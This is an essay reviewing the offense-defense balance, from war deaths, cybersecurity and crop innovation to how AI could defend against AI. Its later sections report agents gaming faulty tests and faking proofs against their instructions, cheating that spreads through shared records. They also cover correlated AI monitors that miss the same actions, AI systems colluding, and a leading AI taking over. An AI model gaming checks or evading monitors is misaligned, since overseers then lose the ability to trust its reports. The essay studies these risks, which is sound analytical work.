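Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, accepts that Tabarrok's graph of war deaths has no long-run trend, but agrees with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that its logarithmic scale makes the record look steadier than it was. Each step up the scale means ten times as many deaths. The rate mostly moves between about 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year, which in today's population of roughly 8.2 billion is the difference between 82,000 and 8.2 million deaths a year.

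Death rates are also a poor guide to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, because they can be high in either case. Cullen points out that, in theory, wars are more common when attacking is easy but last longer when defending is easy. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns gave defenders a huge advantage, and the armies fought for four years with heavy casualties.

Readers of Tabarrok's post suggested that war deaths depend mainly on how many people a nation will sacrifice before it gives up. If a country surrenders after losing 200,000 people, an enemy that kills 500 a day wins in 400 days, and one with better weapons that kills 5,000 a day wins in 40. The death toll is the same in both cases.

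Territory might be a better measure, because easy conquest should leave fewer and larger states. Cullen notes that Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, and is 99% confident that the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1%. This looks like a long trend in favor of the attacker, though it also reflects better transport and administration, and the number of countries has risen greatly since 1945 as empires broke up.

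The worst wars may matter more than the average. Cullen at first thought they had become deadlier, because no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 and several did in later centuries. Vasco Grilo replied that the peak death rate had risen between some centuries and fallen between others, and that this is too little evidence to establish a trend when a few enormous wars dominate the data. He cited a 2018 study in which Aaron Clauset modeled wars between 1823 and 2003 and calculated that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant change.

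The reply persuaded Cullen to move away from that argument, but it also weakens Tabarrok's case. If decades of unusual peace are too short to distinguish from chance, then data this noisy could easily show a flat trend even if a real shift had occurred.

### Computers and gene sequencing

The internet's losses may look stable relative to its size because people don't build or keep online services they can't protect. An online shop that earns a 5% margin before fraud, for example, will lose money and close its website if fraud takes 10% of its sales. Fraud at the surviving shops will therefore usually be below 5% of sales, however good the criminals are. Much stronger attackers would make the internet smaller, but comparing losses with its size would hardly reveal the difference.

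Such a comparison leaves out a big change, the move from breakable wartime codes to modern ciphers. That move shifted the balance in the defender's favor, and people responded by putting more of value online. Without public-key encryption, much of today's online trade would probably not exist.

Keeping losses down also cost money. Tabarrok says the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, or almost fivefold ($1.04^{40}\approx4.8$). He considers this roughly in line with the growth of the economy and of the internet's share in it. Even so, a stable result that depends on rising spending is evidence that defenders kept working. The "digital security equilibrium" that has so far prevented a catastrophic cyberattack is similar evidence.

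The evidence from biology is the weakest of the three. Sequencing only reads a genome. Someone who wants to make a weapon still has to build the pathogen, grow it and spread it. A fall in price also makes no difference until an attacker can afford the whole project. If the price of a weapon falls from 1,000 times what a terrorist group has to 100 times, the number of attacks stays at zero.

Sequencing had been cheap for only about eight years when Tabarrok wrote. As with the absence of nuclear war, such a short record rules out very little. Even with a 20% chance of a major attack every year, the probability of eight years without one would be about 17%.

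### Why the balance might restore itself

Tabarrok explains the stability he sees by arguing that attackers also have to defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to keep other hackers out. If a new technology makes attacking easier, each side gains as an attacker and loses as a defender, so their relative power may hardly change.

This makes most sense for rivals with similar weapons and similar weaknesses. It doesn't apply to a terrorist who is willing to die, or to an attacker who is immune to its own weapon. Cullen gives the example of an AI system that makes the air unbreathable. People would have to spend vast sums on sealed shelters, but the system would suffer little harm if it no longer needed human workers. Even when two sides are evenly matched, both may be in great danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union were.

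His follow-up, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, also argues that people who fear new weapons make the same mistake as forecasters who expected the world to collapse as oil ran out. Those forecasters assumed prices would keep rising but left out the substitutes and new oil fields that high prices would encourage. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any effective protection that costs less than its carriers are worth. Owners of more valuable targets can afford to spend more on defending them.

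That argument explains well why bulletproof glass exists, but it only sets an upper limit on the damage. If the cheapest protection against drones costs $9 billion per carrier and the navy buys it, no carriers sink and a graph of lost ships stays flat, but the drones have still cost the navy $9 billion per ship. The argument also requires that an effective defense can be bought. Americans would gladly pay to be safe from nuclear missiles, but nobody can sell them that safety. Leaded gasoline had a substitute, but the companies that had to give up the profits were not the people whose IQs the lead was lowering.

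Balance may also return too late. Many states have destroyed or permanently conquered their neighbors, and Cullen observes that the conquered gain nothing if the conqueror later has to defend itself against someone else. A temporary advantage can also make war more likely, because the side that has it may want to attack before losing it.

### More than one balance

The offense-defense balance differs from one conflict to another, though Tabarrok treats it as a property of the world at a given time. For example, it may differ between an invasion of a flat country and an invasion of its small, mountainous neighbor.

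| Attack | Cost of attacking : cost of defending | Side with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The flat country tries to seize half of the mountainous one | 3:1 | Defender |
| The flat country tries to seize all of it | 1:1 | Neither |
| The mountainous country tries to seize half of the flat one | 1:6 | Attacker |

The mountains make a limited invasion difficult. But if the flat country tries to conquer the whole mountainous country, the defenders' small army has to spread so thinly that it loses its advantage. If the mountainous country invades instead, its army has to take open plains, which are easy to cross and hard to hold. The balance between attack and defense is different in each of these three cases, even though the two countries and their technology are the same.

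Multiplying the two ratios for seizing half, $3\times\tfrac16=\tfrac12$, roughly measures whether attack or defense suits the pair better. A result below 1 means that both countries do relatively better by attacking, so both have a reason to strike first even though the mountains protect the smaller one. For instance, the flat country has to outspend its neighbor three to one when it attacks but six to one when it defends.

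A defense can increase the danger from another country. Suppose a third country has a contagious biological weapon but hasn't used it because it fears the disease would spread back across the border. If the flat country seals its borders, the third country has less to fear from using the weapon.

The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that more effort helps attackers first and defenders later, both for software flaws and in their model of ground invasions. A claim that technology has left the overall balance unchanged therefore averages over very different cases. Since 1940, for example, the balance has shifted strongly toward defenders in encryption and strongly toward attackers in long-range weapons. Better encryption doesn't protect against missiles, so these changes don't cancel out.

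### Does need produce invention?

Economists have studied the narrower and easier question of whether inventors work more on a problem when it gets worse. They generally do, provided someone will pay for the result.

Popp (1999), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, counted American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 22 energy technologies, such as solar power and the reuse of industrial waste heat. In most of them, patent applications jumped during the energy crises of the 1970s. Applications followed current energy prices more closely than past ones, so inventors reacted quickly. But applications in most fields peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes the earlier peak to diminishing returns, because each invention made the next useful one harder to find.

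A burst of invention also doesn't mean that people will soon use the inventions. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, notes that most patents have little commercial value and that adoption is typically slow at first, then faster, until most potential users have the technology. Disasters, like high prices, lead to more patents. Qing Miao and David Popp reported in 2014 that after floods, droughts and earthquakes, the affected countries patent more technology for limiting the damage from such events, although the size of the response varies. Because these inventions follow the disasters that prompted them, they can only help with later ones.

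Money clearly affects which problems inventors choose. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) measured this effect using the aging of America's baby boomers, which enlarged the market for drugs for the middle-aged and shrank the market for drugs for the young. The advantage of this method is that drug companies didn't cause the change. A 1% increase in the potential market, due to population and income, led to 4% more new non-generic drugs. Actual spending also rose by about 4%, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to the money available.

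*Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* finds a much weaker effect worldwide than Acemoglu and Linn do, with a 10% larger market leading to 2.5% more new treatments. If a market doubled, Acemoglu and Linn's proportional relationship would double the number of new drugs, while this lower estimate would add about 19%. Both results suggest that inventors respond to demand. But demand here means ability to pay, and Acemoglu and Linn cite the economist Michael Kremer's argument that malaria gets too little research because its victims are poor.

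Crop pests show how much this matters. Moscona (2023) presented figures from the world's agricultural patents.

| Pests and plant diseases | Patents for each one |
|---|---|
| Present in the United States | 57.2 |
| Not present in the United States | 11.1 |
| Found only in the United States | 42.1 |
| Found only in India | 1.9 |
| Found only in Brazil | 1.0 |

Indian and Brazilian farmers presumably need protection from their pests as badly as American farmers do. Some of the gap may exist because American inventors patent more of their inventions, but a difference of 20 to 40 times is too large to dismiss.

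### How much harm does invention remove?

In *Does Directed Innovation Mitigate Climate Damage?*, Moscona and Sastry (2022) counted inventions and also estimated how much damage they prevented. Since 1960, American breeders have shifted their work toward crops whose growing areas have become too hot. For the average crop, rising exposure to extreme heat led to about 20% more new varieties. Moscona and Sastry estimated that this innovation had offset 19.9% of the potential loss in farmland value (95% confidence interval 15.3% to 24.5%). The benefit was about $24 billion, which implies that farmers still bore about $97 billion of damage.

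They projected that innovation would offset 13% of the damage by 2100. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can tech save us from worst of climate change effects?* (2022), Moscona thinks this could be too low if biotechnology makes a big advance, such as corn that easily survives extreme heat. But the study covered a rich country that spends heavily on agricultural research, so poorer countries may do worse.

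Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Problems with Poor Proxies*, reanalyzed the data and disputes the 20% estimate because the variable called "innovation exposure" measures heat rather than innovation. For each county, the variable records how much extreme heat the crops it grows suffered in other counties, on the theory that breeders would respond to that heat. But when corn overheats across the country, it probably overheats in that county too, so the variable is almost the same as local heat.

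This matters because extra heat does less harm once a place is already very hot. If most of a crop has died, another hot week can't kill much more. The statistical model would then estimate less damage per degree of heat in counties with high "innovation exposure", even if breeders had produced no better seeds. When Fitzgerald used actual counts of new varieties and patents instead, the protective effect shrank by at least 99.8% and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

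Moscona and Sastry have published a response, so the dispute may not be over. Fitzgerald's counts also have a weakness, because they give a trivial new variety the same weight as a breakthrough. He mainly disputes that the new varieties reduced the damage, and is much less critical of the claim that breeders responded to heat. Still, the 20% figure is too uncertain to prove that innovation protects people, and it is not a large share even if correct.

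The same doubt applies to one of the more encouraging cases. In the 1930s, drought and dust storms damaged more than 400,000 square kilometers of the American Plains. Moscona (2025), in *Environmental Catastrophe and the Direction of Invention*, found that the disaster led to 18% more new varieties for the crop with median exposure, largely without direct government support. This supports the idea that defenses develop on their own. The paper also reports that land lost much less value in counties growing the crops that suffered most elsewhere, but it measures those counties' access to innovation indirectly, in much the same way that Fitzgerald criticized.

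Other methods suggest that people adapt to heat rather poorly. Burke and Emerick (2016), in *Adaptation to Climate Change*, compared the short-run and long-run effects of extreme heat on American crops. If farmers had adapted well, the long-run losses would have been much smaller than the short-run ones. They found that adaptation had offset less than half of the short-run harm, and more likely none.

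*Are We Adapting to Climate Change?* (Burke, Zahid and colleagues, 2024) examined 21 outcomes that depend on climate. Six had become less sensitive to it over time, five more sensitive, and ten showed no significant change. If societies automatically developed defenses against known threats, most of the 21 should have become less sensitive.

*Economic development is key to addressing climate change* argues, however, that growing wealth is improving many of these outcomes, even where sensitivity has not fallen. For example, a farm that harvests 2 tons and loses 10% in a hot year is left with 1.8 tons. If years later it harvests 4 tons and loses 15%, it is left with 3.4. The farm has become more sensitive to heat, but the family has almost twice as much to eat. Such growth counts as a defense only if it would not have happened without the threat, and most of it probably would have.

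### Are warnings too gloomy?

Forecasters may also underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. In a 2016 essay, Stefan Schubert calls this *sleepwalk bias*, the tendency to assume that people will walk into a catastrophe without reacting. His examples include Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution.

Schubert gives two reasons for the bias. Extending a trend is easier than working out how millions of people will respond to it. Forecasters also tend to mix up predictions ("this will happen") with warnings ("this will happen unless we act"). Predictions often frighten people more, so forecasters are tempted to phrase warnings as predictions. If the warning works, the disaster doesn't happen and the forecaster looks foolish.

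Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody acts, and a serious effort would cut that to 10%. A forecaster who ignores the effort will say 40%, four times the actual risk. But if people hear the more accurate 10%, decide the danger is small and make only half the effort, the risk might rise to 25%. Schubert also warned that optimistic predictions can be self-defeating. He presents the bias as one reason to worry less, which other considerations could outweigh, so his claim is much more modest than Adams's law.

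The bias is also hard to measure. One reader of Schubert's essay proposed checking how a representative sample of warnings turned out. The European review of alleged false alarms didn't have such a sample. Schubert guesses that people fail to distinguish between disasters a society is likely to notice and those it isn't, so they are too pessimistic about many threats and not worried enough about some.

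### What is missing from the record

Some of the worst failures of defense left little evidence, because societies that were destroyed often left few written accounts and their conquerors wrote much of what survives. The graph of war deaths also leaves out most of the deaths in the Americas after 1492, because disease killed far more people than fighting did. The peoples who disappeared are an extreme case of societies failing to develop a defense in time, but their deaths barely affect a graph that is supposed to show stability.

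Extinction leaves nobody to keep a record. If 1,000 civilizations each faced a 1% chance of extinction every year, and another 1,000 faced a 0.01% chance, about 366 of the high-risk civilizations and 990 of the low-risk ones would remain after a century. Historians in every surviving civilization would find no extinction in its past. Survival does make it somewhat more likely that a civilization is one of the safer ones, since these were half of the original total and are 73% of the survivors. Philosophers disagree about how much weight survivors should give this reasoning, but even if accepted in full, it is far from proof of safety.

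People may find it hard to imagine a disaster worse than any they have seen. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites research on people living on flood plains, who tended to treat recent floods as the largest they needed to worry about. Dams and levees prevented the smaller floods, so people took fewer precautions. Floods became rarer but so much more destructive that the average yearly damage rose. A society that has dealt with many small threats could make the same mistake about a large one.

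The record also leaves out many successes. Yudkowsky quotes Nassim Taleb's observation that history books don't record "heroic preventive measures". When someone pays for a precaution and no disaster follows, the cost is obvious, but it is hard to tell whether the precaution worked or was never needed. Engineers who fixed the Y2K bug had this problem. A complete record would include more disasters, both those that happened and those that were prevented.

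## Relying on AI to counter AI

No earlier technology could do much of the work of defending people against itself, so history can't show directly whether AI will. But in many past cases a remedy existed long before people used it. AI could shorten that delay by doing some of the work, though it could also leave people less time to prepare.

### Why AI might help defenders more

Banks, governments and software companies outnumber criminals and have far more money. They can also get the best models first, as some did when Anthropic shared a model that found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in about a month. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to encourage such early access, because defenders with the newest model may be able to fix weaknesses before attackers with older models can exploit them.

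AI can also take over protective work that people neglect because it is tedious. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 computers and medical devices, and a technician needs 20 minutes to check whether each one's software is up to date. A full check takes about 1,670 hours, or most of the technician's working year, so the hospital rarely does one. An AI agent could check every device on the network each night.

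The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some early examples. Google's AI agent Big Sleep reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a software flaw in 2025. DARPA is funding tools that translate old C programs into Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory mistakes attackers exploit. Few organizations could afford to rewrite all that code by hand.

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that make defending easier relative to attacking, without giving more power to a central authority. He calls this *defensive acceleration*. For example, he imagines a new virus in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and pocket air testers can detect the virus a day after scientists sequence it. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. The outbreak ends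 in two months, without the constant surveillance that Bostrom considered.

But defenders' wealth helps only if they spend it where the weaknesses are. A large bank can protect itself, but it has little reason to pay for a rural school district's computer security. Attackers can also start sooner. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will change most workplaces slowly, because organizations have to develop products, reorganize work and satisfy regulators. They point out that an attacker can skip these steps. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may still be choosing a supplier a year later.

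### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the defenders' head start an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. This is the time between a capability appearing in the leading AI models and its becoming available to almost anyone. Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

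Toner doubts that such controls can work for long. The first model to reach a given ability may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth as much. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

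She therefore wants governments to use the buffer to prepare. They could help power companies and other essential services improve their security, stockpile protective equipment, and build the capacity to produce vaccines quickly. She offers these as sketches, since she isn't an expert in computer security or biology. All three steps of Bernardi and colleagues' cycle, from identifying a risk to carrying out a response, must fit within that buffer.

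There are two ways to gain more time. Developers can delay releasing powerful open-weight models, and forecasters can identify a dangerous ability before any model has it. Suppose a defense takes $D$ months to deploy, the buffer lasts $B$ months, and people start work $F$ months before the buffer begins because of a forecast. Then

$$\text{months without the defense}=D-B-F,$$

or zero if the result is negative. If a defense takes 18 months and the buffer lasts six, people are exposed for a year. A forecast that gets them to start a year early removes the whole gap, while a one-month delay in releasing a model removes only one month of it. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was an early start of this kind, because the agency launched it in anticipation of AI tools that find software flaws.

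### How long the buffer is now

Researchers usually estimate the buffer by measuring how long open-weight models take to match the scores of leading closed models. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

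Other measures suggest a longer buffer. Barry compares models' abilities in computer security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests may be more reliable, because developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

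Few of the defenses in earlier cases would have been ready in that time.

| Defense | Time it took | Shortfall with a 4-month buffer | Shortfall with a 10-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a known flaw at the median organization | 43 days | None | None |
| First COVID-19 vaccine, from genetic sequence to authorization | 326 days | 7 months | 1 month |
| Platforms' preparation for the 48-hour rule on intimate images | 12 months | 8 months | 2 months |
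| Post-quantum standards, from request to publication | 8 years | Over 7 years | Over 7 years |

Only patching fits this approach easily, and even there attackers can act before defenders do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

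The gap between open-weight and closed models is only a rough measure of the buffer. Attackers sometimes misuse closed models, which leaves defenders with no buffer. One group used Claude to attack about 30 targets. On the other hand, an attacker who downloads an open-weight model may not be able to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3 trillion parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each. That is far more memory than a home computer has, although a criminal group could rent the hardware.

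### Removing hacking lessons from a model

Developers can also delay the spread of hacking abilities by filtering cyberattack material out of a model's training data. This makes sense for open-weight models, because users can easily remove most other safeguards. Bengio and colleagues call filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it can prevent harmful retraining ten times as effectively as defenses added later, although it may also weaken useful abilities.

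Filtering gives defenders less time when models are improving faster. Suppose it lowers a model's score on a hacking test by 10 points. Defenders gain five months if scores are rising by 2 points a month, but only half a month if they are rising by 20. Some open-weight models are improving quickly. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of a model released in July, with particularly large improvements in tasks that involve repeated coding and debugging. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from being good at programming, a skill that developers want to keep.

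### Who prepares during the buffer?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restrictions can gain only a few months, governments should urgently invest in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They consider restricting access brittle, because a single breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train could defeat it. Resilience spreads the defenses across many organizations, so one failure does less damage.

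Kapoor and Narayanan attribute governments' inaction mostly to how governments work. Building resilience requires lawmakers to provide money, agencies to cooperate and many local organizations to act. In their view, the US government is bad at this after decades of adding procedures and giving more people the power to block decisions. A president can restrict an AI company much more easily. Restrictions are also morally satisfying, since the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that neglect resilience now may have to use harsher and less effective measures later.

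This explanation also weakens their case. If the US government coordinates as badly as they believe, it may not build enough resilience within a few months, or even a few years. They might reply that an effective restrictive system would need just as much competence, and would have to keep expanding as models became cheaper.

Private money won't necessarily fill the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that because the benefits of resilience are spread widely, each organization has a reason to spend too little on it, and that AI developers bear only part of the risk they create. The same externality kept lead in gasoline. The report describes known spending on resilience as small compared with investment in AI. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into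 generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes that money will support.

More money might not be enough either, because there is little evidence about which measures work against harms from AI. According to the report, plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, but many other measures are at an early stage or have not been evaluated systematically. Its examples of resilience come from threats that didn't involve AI.

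A defense that works on its own can also fail when something it depends on breaks down. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were late because airline employees couldn't get to work by road or rail. Similarly, a hospital might restore its computers after an attack and still have to cancel surgeries because its laboratory or blood supplier was offline.

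### What AI can't speed up in biology

A software company can send a patch around the world in hours, but a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics first. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorized it 340 days after that. An AI that produced the same design instantly would have saved two days out of 342. AI might help with some later steps, for instance by choosing a design that is easier to make, but researchers still have to wait to see whether volunteers stay healthy.

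Toner's proposals for biology therefore focus on what governments can do before an outbreak, such as developing a universal flu vaccine or drugs that work against many viruses. AI could help a lot here because there is time for trials. Somebody still has to pay for drugs that may never be used, which is the problem that bankrupted Achaogen.

Physical limits slow attackers down too. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skills as well as information. Each of these gives defenders a chance to intervene, whatever AI model the attacker used.

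The sale of custom DNA is one of the most promising places to stop a biological attack, because laboratories usually order it from specialist companies. In *DNA synthesis screening*, a company checks who the customer is before filling an order and compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so Bengio and colleagues recommend screening worldwide, but that requires laws, inspections and agreement between countries, which AI can't provide.

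People can use AI to evade the screening software as well as to improve it. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening programs missed them. The makers updated the programs before the results were published, and the new versions caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work. The defenders used the buffer well, but screening can't be the only defense because about 3% of those sequences still got through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

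Some defenses work without anyone having to recognize the pathogen. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, suggests that better indoor air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, telling people within hours that they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and strengthening people's immune defenses could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures could cut it by a factor of $4\times3\times1.5=18$.

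A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction in transmission would bring this down to one or fewer, so the outbreak would stop growing. But Buterin estimates the total reduction at 10- to 20-fold, and at the low end each case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 people. The original COVID-19 virus spread to about three people per case, so better air alone would have stopped it if, as he estimates, it cuts transmission fourfold.

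These factors are guesses, and the calculation assumes the measures don't overlap. The measures would also require filters or ultraviolet lamps in most shared buildings. A restaurant owner who installs them pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to people her customers would otherwise have infected. She therefore has little reason to buy a filter, even if AI designs a cheaper one.

### When the defender is itself an AI

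Unlike a radar set or a spam filter, an AI agent might pursue goals of its own, and it often needs broad access to be useful. An agent that checks a hospital's devices every night, for example, may need passwords for all of them. If the agent misbehaves, or an attacker takes control of it, the agent or the attacker can use those passwords to tamper with the devices.

Leading developers increasingly use other AI systems to check an agent's work, but Bengio and colleagues warn that people may then struggle to verify this oversight.

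Adding more AI monitors helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each one misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, three monitors will all miss the same action only one time in 1,000. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they will all miss about 5% of harmful actions, or 50 times as many. Similarly, firing more of the missile interceptors couldn't make up for a design flaw they all shared.

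Products that use the same model or similar training data are likely to share flaws. Developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its weaknesses, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and attackers may be able to study the model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A company can fix a flaw in its closed model for everyone at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can publish a fix without being able to make people install it. Hospitals hit by WannaCry had likewise not installed a fix that was already available.

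AI systems that work together can also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

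In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, which usually marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Vaid could change the record's contents and see how the agents behaved.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
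| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| No cheating neighbor, in a network of 256 agents | 2% |
| At least one cheating neighbor, in the same networks | 44% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and a third of the agents who read them cheated too. A defense that catches bad behavior can therefore still spread it if other agents can see what it caught. Vaid suggests that the word "accepted" may act as permission, and that agents can also learn a working method from the record. The second explanation would account for agents copying rejected cheats.

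Agents could also restrain each other. In the large networks, three rounds after the first agents had copied the planted cheat, 30% of agents were cheating without warnings, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. In a smaller experiment, 20% of agents cheated when the warning came before the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it came after.

The results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, so the percentages in the table mostly describe that model. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so neither company's models are always safer. The cheating didn't always last, as none of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated when they moved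 on to a second problem.

Vaid tested programming rather than defense, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But similar behavior has appeared without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical theorems. One discovered that it could make an unproven statement trivially true by changing what the theorem's symbols meant. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent proofs while looking for good techniques.

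The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that unwanted behavior also seems to have spread among a group of OpenAI agents through a message board. It is unclear how much the board contributed, because the agents that found it were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

These results make it risky to assume that many AI defenders are much safer than one. A thousand agents that read the same record may behave more like copies of one agent. Using models from different companies and limiting what they can read from each other should help, although they would also work together less efficiently.

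### When the leading AI is the threat

The historical analogies fit misuse best. Spammers, hackers and hostile governments use a technology against other people, and the defenders can use it too. An AI that acts against its own operators is a different kind of threat, which Toner explicitly leaves out of her argument. She writes that people have long experience of powerful tools reaching bad actors, but none of machines more capable than themselves.

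The adaptation buffer doesn't help with such a threat. It helps against misuse because defenders get the best model before attackers do. But if the best model is itself the threat, the danger begins inside the company that built it, and everyone else has to defend themselves with weaker models.

Buterin makes the best case that defenders could still succeed. He was answering *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters. The defense also doesn't have to be perfect, because an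 AI that already holds a powerful position might not attack if it had a good chance of failing.

He attaches three conditions to this. The leading AI must not control the people or machines responsible for physical security everywhere. It must be unable to hack all their defenses at once. And it must not control the flow of information so completely that nobody sees a need for defense. He thinks AI assistants loyal to their users could help meet the third condition by warning people when a more capable system is trying to manipulate them.

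Training AI systems in similar ways makes these conditions harder to meet. If ten companies run ten separate AI systems that share a flaw, the leading AI could exploit it in all of them. The systems might also cooperate with the leading AI. LeCun's idea of good AIs policing bad ones has the same weakness, since it assumes that the good AIs won't side with the bad ones.

Buterin accepts that defense is unrealistic if one AI gets very far ahead, so he wants advanced AI to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power. This conflicts with Toner's advice on misuse. A short gap between the leading models and the rest makes it harder for one system to dominate, but it also lets criminals and terrorists get dangerous abilities sooner. Giving defenders early access could ease the conflict, but someone would have to decide who counts as a defender, and Buterin distrusts that kind of central control.

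People could also lose control without any attack. Bernardi and colleagues describe a gradual process in which companies, governments and armies hand decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better. Each handover may look reasonable, and people may eventually need AI to check what other AI systems are doing. A defensive AI would have no single harmful event to detect. Bernardi and colleagues mostly suggest rules for people, such as limits on automation in high-stakes decisions and requirements for human oversight.

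Buterin finds short timelines the most compelling objection to defensive acceleration. If superintelligent AI could be about five years away, there may not be time to rebuild the world's software, buildings and medical systems. He would first make people legally liable for harm. This would include the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a reason to secure it.

If that weren't enough, he would want to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies sign an approval every week. That might gain enough time to deploy other defenses, but only if the chips were already in the world's data centers when the emergency began.
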